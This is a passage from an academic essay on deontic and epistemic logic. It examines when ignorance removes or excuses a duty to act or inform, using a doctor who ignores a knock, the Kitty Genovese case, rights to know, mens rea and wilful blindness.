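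If Bethany says nothing, Alice ought to give d, which will not help. If Bethany tells her, Alice ought to give d′. Telling Alice raises the patient's chance of recovery from 0 to 40 per cent. Yet it is bad news for Alice, because the best result she can expect drops from 50 to 40 per cent. To decide whether Bethany ought to speak, we have to use Alice's information to predict what Alice will do and Bethany's to evaluate it.

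Cignarale expresses Bethany's obligation in Deontic Action Model Logic as

O(tell | O(give d′ | K_Alice allergy)).

In words, Bethany ought to tell Alice under the assumption that Alice then ought to give d′ under the assumption that Alice knows of the allergy. The formula is true in the model, but not because telling leads to a better treatment. The logic leaves Alice's choice open when it evaluates Bethany's, so telling and silence each have a value of 20, the average of 0 for d and 40 for d′. Both therefore count as best actions. The formula for silence is false only because Alice would not know about the allergy. If we drop that condition, Bethany also "ought" to stay silent.

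Suppose that d′ worked 60 per cent of the time. Alice would then choose it without Bethany's help, since 60 is more than 50. Telling her would make no difference to the patient, but the formula would still be true. The logic fails here, as it did with the value of a test, because in it later choices do not affect the value of earlier ones.

Working backwards solves the problem. In the original case, Alice gives d if Bethany stays silent and d′ if Bethany tells her. By Bethany's information, d is worth 0 and d′ is worth 40. In the altered case, Alice gives d′, worth 60, either way, so Bethany has no obligation to speak on these grounds. The calculation is simpler than for a test because Bethany already knows the answer and doesn't need to average over possible results. Cignarale notes that the model resembles a game tree but leaves the connection with game theory to future work.

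### When many people could make the call

If Ann had a brother who also knew about Sam's illness, he would tell Uma in some of the best continuations. Telling her would then not be a good action for either of them, unless delay mattered. Default obligations help if the brother might already have told her, because pasts in which he did can go in an outer sphere, but not if he might still do so, because the definition of a good action covers every best future, however implausible.

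Pacuit and colleagues' analysis of the Kitty Genovese murder relies on the same reasoning, since a call from another neighbour would have been just as effective. They compare the case with a waiting room where a child starts crying while her mother is in the bathroom. Nobody in the room has a default obligation to comfort the child either, but everyone can see that nobody is doing so, and someone will typically take responsibility. Neighbours can't see whether someone in another flat has phoned, so each can suppose that someone already has.

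It is still hard to accept that a witness loses the obligation simply because others could act. Suppose one of 38 neighbours is deciding whether to call, and each of the others has an independent 10 per cent chance of calling. The chance that she would be the only caller is 0.9 to the power of 37, or about 2 per cent. If her call would save a life in that case, even this small chance easily outweighs the trouble of calling. On an expected-value account, a larger crowd weakens each person's reason to call but need not remove the obligation. Mrs Koshkin's excuse depends on how good her evidence of earlier calls was.

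The historical case fits the analysis badly. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) examined the trial transcripts, other legal documents and research by Joseph De May, a local historian and lawyer. They found no evidence that 38 people watched the murder or that the witnesses did nothing. The story came largely from an article published in the *New York Times* two weeks after the killing. According to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism*, the newspaper called its reporting "flawed" in 2016.

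Five neighbours testified at the trial. Three had seen Genovese and her attacker together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One saw two people standing close together and went back to bed. Another shouted and frightened the attacker away, and Genovese then got up and walked round the corner, out of sight. The second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it.

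Several residents later said that people had called the police. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, swore that his father had called after the first attack. Manning and colleagues caution that these late recollections cannot establish who called. The prosecutor found only about half a dozen usable witnesses who had seen what was happening, though he believed that many more people had heard screams.

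If this is right, most of the neighbours were more like Uma before Ann's message than like people waiting for someone else to act. They did not know that a woman was being murdered, so they would have had no knowledge-based obligation to call even if they had been alone. Manning and colleagues do not dispute the bystander effect, the well-replicated finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. But that finding describes what people do and doesn't show that they are right to think they have no obligation.

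### The right to know

So far, an agent ought to tell someone something because it will lead to a better outcome. Many duties to inform have another basis. A patient may be entitled to his test result even if it won't change his treatment, and the doctor owes it to him in particular. Li and Markovich (2025), in *A Dynamic Logic of the Right to Know*, use distinctions drawn by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to separate four things that a patient's "right to know" might mean:

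- A privilege: he has no duty not to know the result.
- A claim: his doctor has a duty to tell him the result.
- A power: his doctor has a duty to tell him if he asks.
- An immunity: his doctor cannot take away or alter his claim.

Hungarian law illustrates the difference between a claim and a power. According to Markovich and Roy's *Formalizing the Right to Know*, members of parliament have to publish their declarations of property, whereas local representatives have to do so only if a citizen requests it.

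Markovich and Roy write the claim of expectant parents to know whether their fetus is ill as

O(d→p) E(Kₚill ∨ Kₚ¬ill).

Here O(d→p) expresses a duty that the doctor d owes to the parents p, and E means that the doctor sees to something. She has a duty to the parents to see to it that they know whether the fetus is ill. This formula avoids Åqvist's paradox because the duty concerns knowing *whether*.

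Li and Markovich's own logic concerns the power. In it, one sender, such as a doctor, makes only truthful announcements to one receiver, such as a patient. A policy assigns to each world a collection of ideal information sets, the states of knowledge that the rules allow the patient to have there. Every ideal set contains the world it is assigned to. The doctor ought to announce p when p is true throughout every ideal set that lies inside the patient's present information set. Only these sets matter because truthful announcements can remove possibilities from an information set but never add them.

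Suppose the patient is ill but doesn't know whether he is ill or well. If the policy gives him only a power to know, two information sets are ideal, one containing only the world in which he is ill and one containing both worlds. "You are ill" is false in one of the worlds in the larger set, so the doctor has no duty to announce it. When he asks whether he is ill, every set that leaves the question open stops being ideal. Only the smaller set remains, so the doctor now has a duty to tell him. If the policy had given him a claim to know, the larger set would never have been ideal, and the doctor would have had the duty from the start. *From Knowledge to Action* (Li, Aucher and colleagues, 2025) also defines duties to announce through the receiver's ideal states of knowledge.

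A sender can have a duty to tell a receiver more because of what the receiver already knows. In an example that Li and Markovich take from earlier work on privacy, the receiver knows a fact but not that it is classified, and the policy forbids only this combination. She would comply if she knew neither, but no announcement can make her forget the fact. The sender therefore has a duty to tell her that the fact is classified.

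The definition also implies that the sender ought to announce whatever the receiver already knows. Li and Markovich explain that such an announcement adds nothing to any other announcement. For readers who object, they offer a stricter operator, under which the sender has a duty to announce p only if the receiver does not know it, so the duty depends on ignorance, as Ann's does.

The logic can miss duties when someone asks for more than they have a right to know. Li (2025), in *Reasoning about Epistemic Rights*, describes a receiver who has a right to know whether p but must not learn q, where both are true. Suppose a patient asks whether he (p) and another patient (q) have both tested positive. He has no right to the answer, so in the logic his question changes nothing. But it seems the doctor ought now to tell him his own result.

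### What rights add to duties based on outcomes

A right to know can require someone to speak even when speaking does no good or does some harm. Suppose Bethany can tell Alice only about the allergy, not about an injection this morning that has made drug d safe and fully effective for the patient. Telling her would lower the chance of a cure from 100 to 40 per cent, so a duty based on outcomes would require Bethany to keep quiet. A patient's claim to his result does not depend on such a calculation, and he can give it up. Markovich and Roy describe the right not to know as a patient's power to change his doctor's duty to inform him. Uma has no similar power to release Ann from the duty to tell her about Sam, because that duty exists for Sam's sake.

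Rights also don't depend on shared values. Li discusses a European Court of Justice case in which a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked for meaningful information about how the check worked, and the company refused, citing trade secrets. The court found that the company had infringed the customer's right of access under European data protection law. The 2006 model could not have produced the company's duty to provide this information, because it assumes that everyone wants the same outcome.

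A claim against a named person would also avoid the problem of the neighbours, since a doctor who owes a patient his result cannot excuse herself by saying that a nurse might tell him. Li and Markovich's logic doesn't test this because it has only one possible informant. It also takes the policy as given, so it can be used to derive what a right requires, but not whether anyone should have that right.

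Nor does the logic represent what the sender knows. A doctor can have a duty to announce that her patient is ill even if she has not opened the laboratory's letter. Markovich and Roy suggest adding the condition that she can inform the parents only of what she herself knows, which would connect rights with knowledge-based obligations. If obligation is closed under logical consequence, this condition gives us a duty to find out:

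1. The doctor ought to see to it that the parents know whether the fetus is ill.
2. She can do this only if she knows whether it is ill.
3. Therefore she ought to know whether it is ill.

The condition has exceptions, since she could have the laboratory write to the parents directly. What she has to find out also depends on what they have a right to know. She has to read the letter if they have a right only to the results of tests already done, but she may have to order the test if they have a right to know whether the fetus is ill.

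## Ignorance as an excuse and the incentive to stay ignorant

If the parents have a right to their test result, the doctor cannot escape her duty by leaving the laboratory's letter unopened. But if Uma has obligations to Sam only when she knows that an action is good, she can keep those obligations few by learning little.

### The doctor who does not open the door

Suppose Ann knocks and Uma, who is tired, wants as few obligations as possible. Learning something never cancels a knowledge-based obligation, so if Ann's message changes only what Uma knows, opening the door cannot reduce Uma's obligations, and it adds to them if Sam is ill. The same holds if Uma weights each obligation by how much trouble it is instead of counting them equally.

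Under the 2006 definition, she also breaks no obligation by staying in bed tonight, because opening the door, like running a test, is not a good action in the situations where Sam is well.

Uma can stay ignorant after hearing the knock only if Ann might have knocked for another reason. If the protocol allows Ann to knock only when her father is ill, Uma knows that he is ill as soon as she hears the knock. Uma also needs a motive to stay ignorant, which Pacuit and colleagues rule out by assuming that everyone is ethical. Someone who wants the best outcome has no reason to refuse a message that takes no effort to receive and that she would use well. The incentive affects people who want to meet their obligations with as little effort as possible. A hospital that punishes staff only for neglecting patients they know to be ill therefore gives them a reason not to check who is ill.

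Default obligations change the incentive to stay ignorant but don't remove it. A lazy doctor still has a reason not to check good news about a patient, though she now has a reason to check bad news. If Uma justifiably believes that Sam is well, she has no default obligation to treat him, and opening the door may give her one. If Ann has already told her that Sam is ill, Uma has the obligation, and calling Sam might remove it by showing that Ann made it up. If he really is ill, her obligation is unchanged.

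### Having an excuse and having no obligation

Pacuit and colleagues hold that Uma has no obligation to treat Sam if she is uninformed. One could say instead that she ought to treat him but has an excuse if she doesn't. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, report that philosophers disagree about whether blameless ignorance of the facts removes an obligation, but that few deny it is an excuse.

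An excuse presupposes wrongdoing, so if Uma had no obligation, there is nothing to excuse. The view that ignorance is an excuse therefore needs an obligation that holds whatever the agent knows, such as Horty's objective ought. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (2022) examines how Frank Jackson's argument against such obligations bears on whether full excuses exist.

Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, build on an account by the philosopher Rik Peels, who distinguishes four ways of being ignorant of a truth. Applied to Uma when Sam is in fact ill, they are:

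- Disbelieving ignorance: she believes that he is well.
- Suspending ignorance: she has considered the question and suspends judgement.
- Deep ignorance: she neither believes it, disbelieves it nor suspends judgement, for instance because the question has never occurred to her.
- Warrantless ignorance: she believes that he is ill but does not know it, for instance because she is guessing.

Peels holds that ignorance fully excuses someone for an outcome if she broke an all-things-considered obligation to prevent it but is blameless because of her ignorance. He thinks only disbelieving ignorance and deep ignorance can fully excuse. It also matters what the agent is ignorant of. She may not know that she has the obligation, as in Uma's case, or that she can fulfil it. She may not know how to fulfil it, like the doctor who cannot stop the bleeding. Or she may not foresee the result of her action,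 like the anaesthetist who relies on a mistaken chart.

Peels describes a father who gives his daughter chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. If he has no indication that anything is wrong, he is blameless. In a second version, he has heard on the news that somebody is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. His family often leaves bars open, so he gives it to her anyway. Peels thinks he is to blame here, though less than if he had known the bar was poisoned.

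The father who has heard the news can throw the chocolate away without settling whether it is poisoned, but the father who has never considered poison has no reason to do so. This explains why suspending judgement excuses less than never having thought of the danger. It also suggests that someone can be to blame for an ignorant act without being to blame for the ignorance, since the father may have no way of testing the chocolate but can still avoid the risk. *When ignorance excuses* (2019) likewise rejects the thesis that people who act from factual ignorance are blameworthy only if they are to blame for being ignorant.

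Peels's account can excuse Uma fully if she has never thought about Sam's health, but it excuses her only in part if she lies in bed listening to the knocking and wonders whether he is ill. In the 2006 model, Uma is closer to the second case, because under S5 she is always aware of what she does not know. The model therefore gives no obligation to a doctor whom Peels would partly blame. If spheres are added to the model, Uma can falsely believe that Sam is well, but she still cannot be deeply ignorant, as she is when she has never thought about his health.

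The accounts also disagree about a doctor who correctly believes that Sam is ill because an unreliable gossip told her so. She does not know that he is ill, so she has no knowledge-based obligation to treat him. On Peels's account, however, she lacks a full excuse for not treating him, which seems right because she believes he needs a doctor.

But suspending judgement is not always blameworthy. If someone asked Uma whether a particular neighbour was ill tonight, she would usually have to say she did not know. If the risk is too small to justify the trouble of asking, she does nothing wrong by leaving the question open.

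### A logic of excusable ignorance

Two common ways of formalising ignorance are "the agent does not know whether p" and "p is true but the agent does not know it". Both include suspended judgement, so neither isolates the kind of ignorance that fully excuses. Kubyshkina and colleagues instead use an operator I, which two of them introduced in 2021. Ip is true at a world when p is true there and false at every other world accessible from it. The accessible worlds represent what the agent considers possible, and they do not have to form an information set.

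To represent deep ignorance, they allow worlds to be incomplete, so that p may be true, false or neither. It is neither when the agent does not consider the question. Suppose Sam is ill in the actual world and two other worlds are accessible to Uma:

| Uma's state of mind | "Sam is ill" in one world | "Sam is ill" in the other | Is I(ill) true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes he is well | False | False | Yes |
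| She has never considered it | Neither | Neither | Yes |
| She wonders whether he is ill | True | False | No |

The resulting logic is sound and complete for all models of this kind. One of its axioms is that an agent can be excusably ignorant only of a truth. Another is that an agent who is excusably ignorant of p and of q is excusably ignorant of "p or q". A further rule implies that if Sam is ill and feverish, and Uma is excusably ignorant that he is ill, she is excusably ignorant that he is both. The converse fails, because she may know that he is ill without having thought of a fever.

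Hearing the news ends the excuse, but the usual treatment of announcements gives the wrong result. It removes every world where the announced sentence is not true. If Uma has never considered that Sam is ill, Ann's announcement would remove every world except the actual one. I(ill) would still be true because no other world would remain to make it false, and Uma would even become excusably ignorant of every tautology.

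Kubyshkina and colleagues therefore add a world instead of removing any. The new world contains the announcement, its consequences and all the truths of which the agent was not excusably ignorant. After Ann's announcement, Uma considers a world in which Sam is ill, so I(ill) is false. She also still considers the worlds in which he is not ill, so she is in the same position as the father who has heard the news. The extended logic is also sound and complete.

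The original logic still allows the problem they avoid with announcements. If no other world is accessible to an agent, she is excusably ignorant of every truth, including tautologies. Requiring at least one other accessible world would fix this. Their treatment of false news is also inconsistent. By their definition, an announcement takes effect only if it contradicts nothing true in the actual world, which rules out false announcements. But in discussing the chocolate, they say false news can make the father blameworthy, as long as it doesn't contradict any truth he is not ignorant of.

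The logic has two more important limits in the case of the doctor at the door. An announcement always reaches the agent, so Uma cannot refuse to hear it. Also, I(ill) depends only on her present state of mind, not on how she got there. Suppose she disconnected her doorbell last month to avoid being asked for help and has since forgotten doing so. If it never occurs to her tonight that Sam may be ill, I(ill) is true, just as it is for a doctor who has taken every care.

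### Blame for an earlier failure to ask

A natural remedy is to blame Uma for not finding out, rather than for not treating Sam. Suppose the late knock makes her think there is a 20 per cent chance that he is ill, and Ann would tell her the truth. With the values used for testing, finding out would raise the expected value by 0.2. If getting up lowers it by only 0.01, she ought to open the door. Once she has decided not to, leaving Sam alone has an expected value of 1.6, compared with 1 for treating him. Given what she knows, she is right to leave him alone, so her only mistake was not opening the door.

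Because of the cost threshold, this remedy does not require Uma to investigate everything, even when many small risks add up. If each of fifty neighbours independently has a 1 per cent chance of being ill, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is. But to find out, Uma would have to visit all fifty, and each visit may be more trouble than a 1 per cent chance of illness justifies.

It does mean Uma is equally at fault for staying in bed whether Sam turns out to be ill or well. People who think she is more to blame if he dies will want blame to depend on the outcome too.

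The case is harder if Uma did not realise that she ought to inquire. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two views of when people are culpable for their ignorance. According to volitionism, they are culpable only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. According to attributionism, they are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. If Uma disconnected the doorbell without realising that anyone might need her, volitionists would excuse her, but attributionists would hold her culpable if she failed to realise it because she didn't care.

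Volitionism makes it difficult to find a starting point for blame. Uma may be excused for not inquiring because she did not know that she should, and she may also be excused for not knowing that. Another entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the tracing problem. Attributionism avoids the regress, but it requires judging what Uma cares about, and none of these logics represents what she cares about.

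Someone may also fail to ask because nobody appears to have anything to say. *Moral responsibility, culpable ignorance and suppressed disagreement* discusses people who silence others and then take their silence for assent, unaware that the silenced people have information that could prevent harm. If Uma has scolded Ann for disturbing her in the evening, Ann may not knock at all. Uma has no reason tonight to suspect that anything is wrong, so any blame must be traced to the scolding.

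### What a reasonable person would have known

The law often blames people for ignorance without requiring an earlier decision not to ask. Broersen (2009) formalises several grades of guilt from American criminal law in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*. A person acts knowingly if she is certain that her conduct will lead to the result. She acts recklessly if she is aware of the circumstances but goes ahead where a law-abiding person would have refrained. She acts negligently if she is unaware of circumstances and consequences that a reasonable person would have been aware of. Under strict liability, her state of mind is irrelevant.

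Broersen marks wrongdoing with a special proposition V, for "violation". In his logic, actions take effect at the next moment. For strict liability, an agent a ought to ensure p when every choice that does not guarantee p guarantees V:

□(¬[a]p → [a]V).

The other grades come from adding knowledge to the condition:

| Grade | A choice is a violation if |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | it does not guarantee p |
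| Recklessly | the agent does not know that it guarantees p |
| Between recklessly and knowingly | the agent knows that it does not guarantee p |
| Knowingly | the agent knows that it guarantees not-p |

Let p be "Sam is not left ill and untreated". If Uma stays in bed while Sam is ill, she commits a violation under strict liability and recklessness, but not under the other two, because for all she knows he is well and p will be true anyway.

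Broersen's formulas make recklessness more demanding than strict liability, although he describes strict liability as the most demanding grade because it allows no excuse based on the agent's state of mind. Nobody can know that a choice guarantees p if it does not, so every violation under strict liability is also one under recklessness. If Uma stays in bed and Sam happens to be well, she violates the obligation under recklessness but not under strict liability.

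If recklessness is defined as failing to guarantee p while being aware of the risk, it becomes the same as strict liability in S5. An agent in S5 who does not know that her choice is safe always knows that she does not know it, so the awareness requirement excludes nobody. To separate recklessness from strict liability, the logic must allow agents to overlook a possibility, as the logic of Kubyshkina and colleagues does.

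Broersen places negligence under strict liability too, since the agent is liable whatever she knows. Ramírez Abarca proposes formulas that distinguish the grades better. In these formulas, an agent is reckless only if she believes that her act may lead to the forbidden outcome. She is negligent only if a second, "reasonable" agent knows that the outcome is forbidden and that the act leads to it.

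It is hard to decide what the reasonable agent knows. If she knows only what Uma could see and hear from bed, she doesn't know that Sam is ill, and Uma is not negligent. But if she would have opened the door, she would have found out, and Uma is negligent. We can say that a reasonable doctor would have opened the door only if we already think that Uma ought to have opened it, so here the standard of the reasonable person depends on the duty to inquire.

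Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a numerical version of what an agent could easily have known. He is concerned with companies that search their records with AI and other information systems. Each procedure for establishing a fact gets the score

1/(1 + t/τ) × (1 − ε),

where t is its expected cost, τ is a reference cost and ε is its error rate. A company has constructive knowledge of a fact, meaning that the law treats it as knowing, if its best available procedure scores above a threshold. For actual knowledge, it must also have run the procedure.

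Suppose a hospital can search its database for a patient's allergies in one minute with an error rate of 5 per cent, and τ is nine minutes. The score is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If the threshold is 0.8, the hospital counts as knowing about the allergy even if nobody has looked. If a search of paper files takes 27 minutes with the same error rate, the score is about 0.24, below the threshold.

The score measures the hospital's ability to find out whether there is an allergy. Perrier sometimes treats it as if it also depended on the answer. In one of his examples, a reliable monitoring system shows that a medical device fails too often, and he concludes that the claim "the device is safe" gets a low score. But the formula doesn't include the result, so an easy and reliable check gets a high score whatever the outcome.

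This approach also attributes too much knowledge if easy access is enough. The hospital may be able to run any one of a million searches in a second, but running them all one after another would take more than eleven days. Each search passes the threshold, so the hospital would count as knowing a million facts that it had no time to look up. We can avoid this by requiring a reason to run a particular search, such as a doctor being about to prescribe a drug. Perrier limits the problem by considering only legally relevant facts, but a large hospital has many of those.

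His account of recklessness and negligence is easier to apply. A company is reckless if it relies on a procedure it knows is unreliable, such as using a car's vision system in snow after testing it only in sunshine. It is negligent if it fails to maintain systems that would let it know a reasonable share of the important facts. A hospital without usable allergy records would be negligent in this sense even before any patient was harmed.

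### Treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. Perrier cites *United States v. Jewell*, in which the court accepted suspicion and deliberate avoidance as a substitute for actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court required that the fact be highly probable and that the defendant take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Perrier would count a company's choice not to run a very cheap and reliable check as evidence of wilful blindness. In one of his examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about suspicious transactions, and a manager tells staff not to search for them until the next audit.

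In the logic of knowledge-based obligation, this means giving Uma the information set she would have had if she had opened the door. If Sam is ill, she then has an obligation to treat him and gains nothing by staying in bed. But a 20 per cent chance of illness is not high, so Uma would not be wilfully blind if she ignored a knock alone, although she ought to answer it. She would be wilfully blind if she heard Ann shouting that her father had collapsed and put in earplugs to avoid hearing the rest.

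Even then, Uma does not have the knowledge. She may not know what is wrong with Sam or which drug he needs, so she cannot knowingly give him the right treatment. The imputed obligation is useful for assigning blame afterwards, but its only guidance for her tonight is to go and find out.

Ramírez Abarca's (2023) *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* can describe Uma's fault without assuming she knew that Sam was ill. An agent is responsible for a conscious omission if an outcome occurs, she knows that she is not guaranteeing its prevention, and she could knowingly have prevented it. Uma does not knowingly leave Sam untreated, because for all she knows he is well. But she does knowingly go to sleep without finding out why Ann came, and she could knowingly have prevented that by opening the door. Whether she is to blame still depends on whether she ought to have opened it. That is doubtful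 in Ramírez Abarca's logic if opening the door has any disadvantage, because his oughts rest on dominance, but on the expected-value account she does have that duty.

Deliberately avoiding knowledge can also be the right choice. Researchers in a blinded drug trial avoid learning which patients receive the drug, and a patient may decline to learn his own test result. Suppose Uma works at the hospital that treats Sam, suspects that he is ill, and could open his medical file in seconds. If she leaves it closed out of respect for his privacy, we would be wrong to treat her as knowing its contents. Perrier's definition covers only "admissible" procedures, so we can exclude those that would violate a patient's privacy. Uma can still go next door and ask Sam how he is, which lets him decide what to tell her.
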